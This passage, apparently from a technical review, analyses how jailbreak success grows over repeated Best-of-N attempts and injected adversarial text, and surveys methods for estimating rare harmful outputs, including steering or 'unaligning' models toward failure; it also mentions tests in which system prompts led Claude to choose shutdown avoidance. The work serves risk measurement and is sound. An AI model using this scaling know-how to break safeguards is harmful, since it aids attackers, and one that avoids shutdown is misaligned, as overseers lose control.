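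In those pooled figures the hazard appears to fall quickly, but the pattern varied between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. Agents told to act as a child had 8.65 times the odds of failing at a given step compared with agents told to act as an adult. Because Bogdanov and colleagues assigned these conditions themselves, they could separate such differences from the effect of time, which is impossible with a single outcome for each METR task.

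To do so, they fitted a discrete-time hazard model,

ln(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + Xβ,

where h is the hazard at step t, α_t is a separate baseline for each step, and Xβ adds the effects of the model and the instructions. This makes no assumption about whether the hazard rises or falls, but each condition has to shift the log-odds by the same amount at every step. A single baseline shape therefore cannot reproduce both a model that fails early and one that fails late. The flexibility also has a cost for forecasting. With a separate parameter for each of the 20 steps, the model has no value for step 21, and predicting one would require an assumption about the shape of the hazard, such as a Weibull curve.

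## Repeated attempts and the dispute over the power law

Some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, so the mixture problem that complicates agents' hazard rates also arises when an attacker tries many times. The data are better here because attempts are easy to repeat. Researchers can try each request thousands of times, fit a curve to the early attempts and check it against the later ones. Most studies of context length lack such a test. Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve, and one group reports that it depends on the length of the text an attacker adds.

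### The Best-of-N curve

For the Best-of-N attack, Hughes and colleagues altered each request by scrambling letters, changing capitals at random and corrupting a few characters. Over as many as 10,000 attempts per request, the results roughly followed

−ln ASR@N = a·N^(−b).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) later fitted values of a = 3.44 and b = 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. With these values, the formula predicts success on 44% of requests within 100 attempts and 82% within 10,000, compared with measured rates of 41% and 78%. The fitted exponents for text ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

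The exponent depends on the attack as well as the model. Success also rose when Hughes and colleagues repeated the requests without altering them, but more slowly. After 500 attempts on GPT-4o, the altered requests had succeeded 22 times as often as the unaltered ones.

Hughes and colleagues then tested whether the power law extrapolates by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average errors were 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones.

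The testing procedure could distort the curve. Testing of each request stopped at the first apparent success, and people checked the flagged answers afterwards. If they rejected an answer, the request counted as a failure, even though more attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues say this caused the false plateaus in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

Stopping early also makes it hard to estimate how vulnerable each request is. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, and a researcher estimates that chance as one divided by the number of attempts until the first success. This estimate averages 4.7%, because early successes pull it up. A curve built from such records could be too high at small N, which would make the fitted exponent unreliable.

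Adding many-shot examples to Best-of-N, which lengthens the prompt, cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. (The paper calls this a 28-fold improvement, but these figures give about 22-fold.) This is good evidence that a longer input can replace many attempts. But a comparison at a single success rate doesn't show whether the examples changed the power law's exponent or only the height of the curve.

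### How averaging produces a power law

If attempts are independent, the failure probability for a single request can't follow a power law. A request that succeeds with probability p on each attempt fails all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual requests in the Best-of-N data behave this way, and the power law appears only in the average over requests.

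Each request has some probability p of being broken on a single attempt. After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have been broken and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a density produces a power law with exponent b and that, under mild conditions, only such a density can.

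The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, gives an exact example. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1), so it has the required form near zero, with b = α. Multiplying the density by (1−p)^N just adds N to the second exponent. The average is therefore a ratio of two normalising constants:

unbroken share = [Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N)] / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)] ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α),

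where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. When the unbroken share is small, it almost equals −ln ASR@N, so this agrees with the law that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average success rate per attempt is 9.1%. The table compares the unbroken share under this distribution with the share if every request had that same rate.

| Attempts | Identical requests | Beta-distributed requests |
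|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 4.2% |

Under the Beta distribution, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually divides the unbroken share by only 2.5. A single-attempt test can't distinguish the two columns, even though a persistent attacker poses a very different risk in each.

This also explains why success on Llama 3 8B, an exception in the Best-of-N data, rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the budget, so no group of requests with success rates near zero slowed the rise in the average.

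The exponent therefore depends on the requests chosen as well as on the model and the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include items of varying difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to study results with a striking pattern.

### Forecasts from 100 attempts per request

The simple way to forecast ASR@N is the formula Shah and colleagues used, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is a request's success rate in a small test. As in their comparison, the formula predicts that a request with no successes in the test will never succeed, no matter how many attempts are made.

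Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this problem by estimating the whole distribution of success rates. They try each request n times and count the successes. They then find the α and β that make these counts most likely, assuming that the success rates follow a Beta distribution. Finally, they extend the measured result with

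unbroken share at N = (unbroken share at n) × (n/N)^α.

If 26% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 26% × 10^−0.4, or about 10%.

They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The largest error was about six points, for altered text on GPT-4.1 mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate 88.6%.

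This result is useful for estimating ASR within a few points, but it is weaker evidence for the exact law. Six of the 12 measured rates were above 97%, where there is little room for a forecast to be too high. A small error in ASR can also mean a large relative error in the share of requests that remain unbroken. In one case, the forecast ASR was 99.71% and the measured ASR was 99.97%, so the forecast unbroken share was 0.29%, about ten times the measured 0.03%.

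Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was correct to two decimal places. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts also tended to be too low when the final success rate was high. Forecasts would be too low if the exponent kept rising beyond the range of the fit, but other departures from the Beta distribution could have the same effect.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, altered text succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. Altered text overtook ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A developer who tests only single attempts could therefore focus on the wrong attack.

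### Exponential growth with injected text

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the unbroken share fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts for plain requests, but could fall exponentially when adversarial text was added. The added text came from two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN. The researchers tested Llama and OLMo models on several benchmarks, with Mistral 7B as the judge.

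Their explanation starts with an assumption about the safest requests. Each request has some probability of a safe answer, and e^(−μ) is the highest value that this probability can approach. A second number, ν, sets how quickly requests become rare close to that limit. For large N, the unbroken share is then approximately

C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN),

where C is a constant.

If μ is zero, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe and the result is a power law, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem. If μ is positive, every request has at least a fixed minimum chance of a harmful answer, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With μ = 0.001, this factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000, so its effect would be hard to detect in a test that stopped at 100 attempts.

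Halder and colleagues use a spin glass as an analogy to explain why injected text might make μ positive. A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet whose many parts pull on one another in conflicting ways and can settle into many low-energy states. In the analogy, each state is a possible answer, and some clusters of states are unsafe. Injected text makes the unsafe clusters more likely. When this effect is weak, some requests remain almost perfectly safe, but when it is strong, every request has some chance of an unsafe answer.

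The physics analogy offers a possible mechanism, but the curves are not evidence for it, because the assumption about the safest requests produces the same power law on its own.

The evidence that length causes the change is also limited. In one version of the work, Halder and colleagues report power-law growth for short injections and exponential growth for long ones, and they attribute the change to the longer text. Their June 2026 account instead describes the injections as weak and strong. The two attack methods differ in much more than length, and the example of injected text they give is only about a dozen words long. Applying the result to contexts of thousands of tokens would be risky.

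The shape of the curve also depends on the model. Under attack, it stayed close to a power law for a stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, but bent away from one for Llama 3.2 3B. The same text may therefore influence one model strongly and another weakly, and a law based only on the length of the text could not represent that difference.

### A law without a fixed exponent

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law has no fixed exponent and that the exponential growth comes from testing a limited set of requests. The main experiments used 400 harmful requests and two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Biroli mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, rather than changing characters. This method requires access to the model's internals.

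The proposed model treats each attempt as a jump over a barrier. The chance that one answer is unsafe is

p = e^(−A − h/T),

with a maximum of 1. A is the request's baseline safety, h is an extra barrier that varies randomly with each alteration, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A follows a normal distribution across requests. For each request, h follows an exponential distribution, and the rate of that distribution varies between requests too. The five fitted parameters are the mean and spread of A, the mean and spread of the logarithm of that rate, and the correlation between the two.

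If the attacker samples only one answer per alteration, the prediction depends only on each request's average success rate, which is approximately log-normal across requests. For forecasts of ASR@N, the model therefore reduces to a log-normal distribution with a mean and a spread. The dispute with Feng and colleagues is mainly about whether success rates are log-normal or Beta-distributed.

A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with extremely low success rates, so the local exponent (the steepness of the curve at a given N) keeps rising slowly as N grows. On Qwen2.5 3B, Biroli measured a local exponent of 0.1 at two attempts and more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

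A rising exponent alone does not rule out a Beta distribution. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the local exponent rises from about 0.14 at two attempts to 0.39 at 100, then levels off at 0.4. The results for Qwen2.5 7B are better evidence against a Beta distribution, because the exponent kept rising over a range where no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the judge, the exponent was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A stricter judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave lower values that also kept rising.

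### The test at 10,000 attempts

Biroli fitted the laws to data from up to 100 alterations per request and compared their predictions with separate runs of 10,000. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast of the unbroken share was off between 100 and 10,000 attempts. "Both" means an attempt counts as a success only if both judges flagged the answer.

| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta | Power law |
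|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The barrier model had the smallest error in every row. It also did better than the Beta law when Biroli fitted both to half of the requests and tested their predictions on the other half. This test is harder, and it is more useful because a developer can't try every request in advance.

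However, these forecasts needed a lot of data. Biroli sampled 300 answers for each of the 100 alterations, so the barrier model's fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the 10,000-attempt runs it predicted. The forecasts extrapolate to more alterations, not to more answers in total. Feng and colleagues used only 100 answers per request to forecast 1,000, so the results don't show that the barrier model would beat their method when few answers are available.

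The fitting method also mattered about as much as the choice of law. An earlier method left out requests with fewer than three successes. With that method and the "both" labels, the same barrier model was wrong by a factor of 1.47 on the 3B model and 1.67 on the 7B model, worse than the Beta law. The current method keeps requests with no successes and treats them as evidence that the success rate is low. This method came in a revision of the paper, so Biroli may have chosen it after seeing the results at 10,000 attempts.

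Another concern is that the Granite judge flags many harmless answers. Based on a human check of 500 answers from Qwen2.5 3B, an estimated 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. For the 20 hardest requests, 97 of the answers flagged only by Granite had a clear human label, and just 2 of those were harmful, so the Granite curve for these requests mostly measures how long it takes for a false alarm to occur. The forecasts under the stricter labels are therefore more relevant to safety, and they were also the most accurate.

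These results don't directly overturn the findings on commercial models. Biroli tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ran the 10,000-attempt tests only on the two Qwen models, using internal noise. The barrier model also fitted results from a version of Hughes and colleagues' character changes, but only with up to 100 alterations. It doesn't cover attacks that use earlier answers to improve the next attempt. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran studied a range of attacks, including some of this kind, and fitted another curve, a saturating exponential, to how success changed with the attacker's computing budget.

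### Is the exponential growth real?

In a finite set of requests, the unbroken share must eventually fall exponentially if every request has some chance of success. Once the easier ones have all been broken, only the hardest matters. If there are P requests and the hardest has success probability p_min, the unbroken share becomes

(1 − p_min)^N / P.

Biroli tested this explanation by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the barrier model until its hardest request began to dominate, and then its curve became exponential. This happened later in larger subsets, as expected if the limited number of requests causes it. On Qwen2.5 3B, the change came at around 100 attempts when Granite was the judge, but the fitted model put it at about 20,000 for HarmBench, which is more attempts than the test covered. Granite's false alarms probably explain much of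 that difference, because they give even the hardest requests an apparent success rate of about 1.4%.

The same effect could explain Halder and colleagues' results without a change of law. Effective injected text raises the success rate on even the hardest requests, so the exponential part of the curve starts early enough to observe. Without that text, or against a stronger model, the attack may never succeed on the hardest requests during the test, and the curve still looks like a power law. If longer text makes the attack stronger, length would seem to change the law when it had only made the exponential part start earlier.

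But Biroli did not run this test on Halder and colleagues' data or with injected text. Both explanations predict the same kind of curve on a fixed set of requests, but they differ on what should happen as researchers add more. If injected text gives every request a minimum chance of success, the fitted μ should settle at a positive value. If the exponential growth comes only from the limited set, μ should keep falling as harder requests enter the sample. Halder and colleagues could check this by fitting their law to subsets of different sizes. To test the effect of length itself, they would also need to vary the length of the text while keeping the attack method the same.

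The next table shows how similar the competing laws can look at first. The Beta column repeats the earlier example, and the exponential column multiplies those values by e^(−0.001N). The log-normal column uses a distribution chosen to match the Beta column at 10 and 100 attempts. All figures are unbroken shares.

| Attempts | Beta | Log-normal | With exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
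| 100 | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.0002% |

With 159 requests, the Beta law predicts that about 17 will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and the log-normal law predicts about 10. If a test found 10, the 95% Wilson interval for the unbroken share would run from 3.5% to 11.2%, which includes both predictions. At 10,000 attempts, the predictions fall to about seven and about one, so the result would depend on a few unusually hard requests. Researchers therefore need many more requests, as well as more attempts, to settle the dispute. A larger set would also better represent real use, where a model receives far more varied requests than any benchmark contains and the riskiest one may matter most.

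## Estimating failures too rare to observe in testing

A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will appear about ten times in ten million samples. Ten occurrences are enough to estimate the rate only to within about 30% (one standard error), and getting to within 10% takes 100 million samples. Few evaluations are close to this large, but ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day.

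The overall failure rate depends on what fraction of queries are dangerous and how often a dangerous query produces a bad answer. A rate of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, or that one query in a million produces a bad answer every time. Sampling one answer to each of ten million different queries would give about ten failures in both cases. The difference matters to an attacker, who in the second case needs to find only one dangerous query to get a bad answer every time.

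### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the first unknown by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand queries that all produce harmless answers get the same result in a pass-or-fail test, but their elicitation probabilities can differ enormously. The largest ones give some idea of how high the probabilities would get in a bigger set of queries.

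The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

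(The paper prints the last formula with the wrong sign in front of b.) Written in terms of probabilities, the forecast is

−ln p(n) = C·n^(−α), with α = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

This is the many-shot power law without a floor, except that n is the number of queries instead of the number of examples in a prompt. In the hypothetical example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the rest are forecasts.

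| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three distributions, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S becomes nearly straight at high scores. They do not prove that elicitation probabilities behave this way, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

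### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen with many more. In most tests, the unwanted behaviour was producing a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because a model's output probabilities give the chance of a fixed text without sampling. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, not just the highest ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

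| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. These errors are less serious than they sound because some of the probabilities were as low as 10^−40, and mistaking 10^−30 for 10^−34 has no practical consequences.

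A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to what a developer needs. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained a keyword, regardless of wording. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and correctly predicted three times out of four whether that probability would exceed 50%. This is useful for deciding where to test further, but probably not for certifying that a model is safe.

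They also tested behaviour without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 for the tail fit and 0.12 for the baseline. These errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

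All these forecasts assume that queries in real use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both sets from the same pool. But real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The deployments in the study were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

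### A dangerous group that the test misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out when the forecast will be too high or too low. When the fit uses ten scores and the deployment is up to 10,000 times the size of the test, the fitting procedure itself tends to overestimate. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' results, where the tail fit underestimated the highest probability only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The shape of the real tail can add to the upward bias or partly cancel it.

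The forecast can be far too low when the test misses a small group of high-risk queries. Suppose 0.15% of queries belong to such a group. A test of 100 queries has an 86% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from queries outside the group, and a line that fits those scores perfectly may still greatly underestimate the risk in deployment.

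Even a perfect forecast of ψ(n) is not an upper limit for n queries. By definition, each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding ψ(n), so the chance that at least one of n queries does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for large n.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. At each training step, they split a pool of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast deployment failures from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. At first, this often made models more predictable by making them less safe, so they blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a query.

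In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most attacks were moderately strong, and a rare group used text optimised to extract the password. The training cut the squared error of the forecast for the riskiest prompt by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training reduced leaks just as much, but it cut the squared error by a factor of less than 20 and changed the model's normal behaviour far more.

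The final test used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as in training, so it doesn't show that the forecasts would be accurate for a kind of attack absent from training. Results on a small navigation task were less clear. The new method reduced squared error 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for ordinary training. It did better than ordinary training only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts, which brought the reductions to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

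### Importance sampling

The second unknown is how often one particular query produces a bad answer. Importance sampling estimates this by drawing answers from an altered model that fails often, then correcting for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of answer x and q(x) is the altered model's, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight. On average, the estimate equals the true probability, as long as the altered model can produce every bad answer that the original can.

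Suppose there are only two bad answers, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.009% and 0.001%, so the true failure rate is 0.01%. If the altered model gives them probabilities of 45% and 5%, each has a weight of 0.0002. A hundred samples from the altered model will contain about 50 bad answers, and the estimate will be about 50 × 0.0002/100, or 0.01%. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 samples to produce as many failures.

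Now suppose the altered model favours the rarer failure. The original gives A a probability of 0.001% and B 0.009%, while the altered model gives A 50% and B only 0.01%. A hundred samples will probably contain about 50 copies of A and none of B, so the estimate is 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate. Every failure in the sample has the same weight, so the weights don't reveal the error. In about one run in 100, B appears with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate jumps to 90 times the true rate. The method is still correct on average over many runs, but a single run is unreliable.

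Long answers make this harder, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the original model's probability is 1.1 times the altered model's at each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 14,000.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to make the altered model. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations as the model generated text. To keep the weights stable, they could mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

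They first showed that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

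Importance sampling generally matched the rates from those 10,000 samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But 10,000 direct samples contain on average only one failure at that rate, so they can't be used to check estimates for much rarer failures. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the direct samples, which are the ones where the method would be most useful.

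An estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the request in general, because small changes in wording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the riskiest rewording. Nobody could verify the first number, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

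These estimates can also provide the elicitation probabilities for a forecast over queries. Jones and colleagues usually had to use the probability of one fixed sentence instead. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This test was easy because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and rewordings of nearly every request must have appeared in both.

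### Testing estimates down to one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They trained small additions to the model's weights to make an event more likely, while penalising large departures from the original model. The training needs a signal that shows which changes would bring the model closer to the event, but it doesn't need examples of the event.

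Their events were harmless and had precisely known probabilities. Most consisted of a chosen token appearing somewhere in a passage of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so each passage it generates provides an estimate of the event's probability, even if the chosen token never appears. Averaging these estimates over many passages gave accurate reference values down to about one in a billion.

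On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, the method estimated probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 for events in 50-token passages. It needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Preparing the altered model for each event took another 38,400 samples, plus training. Counting all computation, direct sampling took about 950 times as much as the method. For a much more common event, with a probability of 0.26%, the method took about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling.

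This is the strongest check on accuracy in any of these studies, but the events were unusually easy to train towards because Yang and colleagues could specify exactly which token to promote. Gains were much smaller when three tokens had to appear in any order, at most 11-fold including training. A failure such as an agent deleting important data could happen in many more ways, and there may be no good signal to guide training towards all of them. Any that the altered model doesn't produce will also be missing from the samples used to check it.

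### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting avoids altered models by dividing a rare event into more likely stages. A probability of 10^−6 can be written as six steps of 0.1:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage 6 | stage 5).

At each stage, the researcher keeps the runs that got far enough, copies them and continues from the copies. With six stages of 1,000 independent runs each, or 6,000 runs in total, the relative standard error would be about √(6 × 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. This calculation is idealised because it treats the runs as independent, but copied runs share a history, and some may have no realistic chance of going further.

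Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics, keeps a fixed number of partly written answers, each with a weight. At regular checkpoints, it groups similar answers, then copies some and drops others until the groups are about the same size. It adjusts the weights to keep each group's total weight the same. The original model generates all the text, and the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped.

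The gains from splitting are small so far. On one prompt for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling at estimating how often the model wrote toxic stories. It grouped answers by the model's internal activations at first and by a toxicity score later. Grouping answers at random was about a fifth as efficient as direct sampling, and 91% of those runs estimated the rate as zero. Splitting works well only if you can tell from an unfinished answer how likely it is to end badly, which may be hard after a few words of a story.

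The published comparison makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The reference rate of 1.24 × 10^−5 comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it is uncertain by nearly 30%, and errors of 1% and 4% relative to it are not meaningfully different. The best version's estimates averaged 1.29 × 10^−5, but their standard deviation between runs was larger, at 2.0 × 10^−5.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with 1,024 samples per run. In two of the three categories in the main results, the failure rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, and the estimates varied between runs about as much as direct sampling would. In the third, the failure rate was 0.25% and the estimates varied less than half as much, though this is based on only five runs.

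A clearer advantage is that researchers can reuse the samples if they change their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as toxic, the best weighted ensemble estimates stayed within a few per cent of the reference. At the broadest definition, estimates that reused samples from two methods that use altered models, including Angell and colleagues', were about 60% too low, because those models' samples were concentrated on the original, narrower target.

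A related approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo, repeatedly changes part of a text, favouring changes that raise a score, and then corrects for this preference. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples, with only eight million generations. No one can check a rate that low by direct sampling. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it was accurate for moderately rare ones but found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method and tested a different kind of event, but their result is a reason to be careful with the lowest estimates.

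### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Safety training changes a model's token probabilities, and reversing the change can make failures common again. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine the model from before the training, M, with the one from after it, N:

ln p_α = ln p_M + α(ln p_M − ln p_N) − ln Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go further in the unsafe direction than either model. The researchers measure the failure rate at a value of α where failures are frequent, then follow the curve back to the real models.

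Pernice and Aranguri had done this earlier in 2026, in a post called *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. As Reichherzer and colleagues describe it, they measured the failure rate at several values of α and fitted a straight line to its logarithm. ALE needs only one value, because the failures themselves reveal the slope. The slope s of the log failure rate equals the average, over the failing answers, of how fast each answer's log-probability changes with α. A rate P measured at α then gives an estimate at any other point β:

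P(β) = P(α) × e^((β − α)s).

In the paper's main example, the model has to compare two secret strings without leaking information through the comparison's running time. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%. If the slope were 2, the estimated rate for the trained model at α = −1 would be 0.12 × e^(−11), or about 2 in a million. With a slope of 1.8, the estimate would be three times as high. Both estimates assume that the line stays straight over this long range, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

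It often stayed straight enough. For versions of Qwen3-8B on coding tasks, 37 of 41 estimated failure rates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Each estimate used one batch of 1,024 labelled answers, though choosing α took roughly 2,000 more that needed no labels.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same answers. On one coding task, the trained model's real failure rate was 0.012%, but none of the programs behind those failures appeared in the amplified batch. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, which gave no sign of the error. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high.

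The line was not always better. Its estimate was eight times too low on another task whose failures were mostly missing from the batch, and five times too high on one where nearly all of them were present. Importance sampling was usually more accurate when the batch covered the real failures well, but an auditor would not know whether the batch did. Running both methods on the same batch can expose some problems, though they can agree and still miss a type of failure that is absent from the batch.

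### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Rarest rate checked | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail fit over queries | Probability of a fixed answer, or text alone with many samples per query | Riskiest of up to 90,000 queries | A rare group of dangerous queries is missing from the test |
| Importance sampling with steering | Weights, plus safe and unsafe examples | About 10^−4 | The steered model rarely produces some of the real failures |
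| Iterative unalignment | Weights, plus a training signal for the event | About 10^−9, for chosen tokens | The signal leads to only some of the ways to fail |
| Weighted ensemble | Unfinished answers and a score; internal activations for the best results | About 10^−5 | Most runs miss the failure because early text doesn't reveal it |
| ALE | All token probabilities from two versions of a model | A few in 10^5 | The log failure rate bends between the measured point and the real model |

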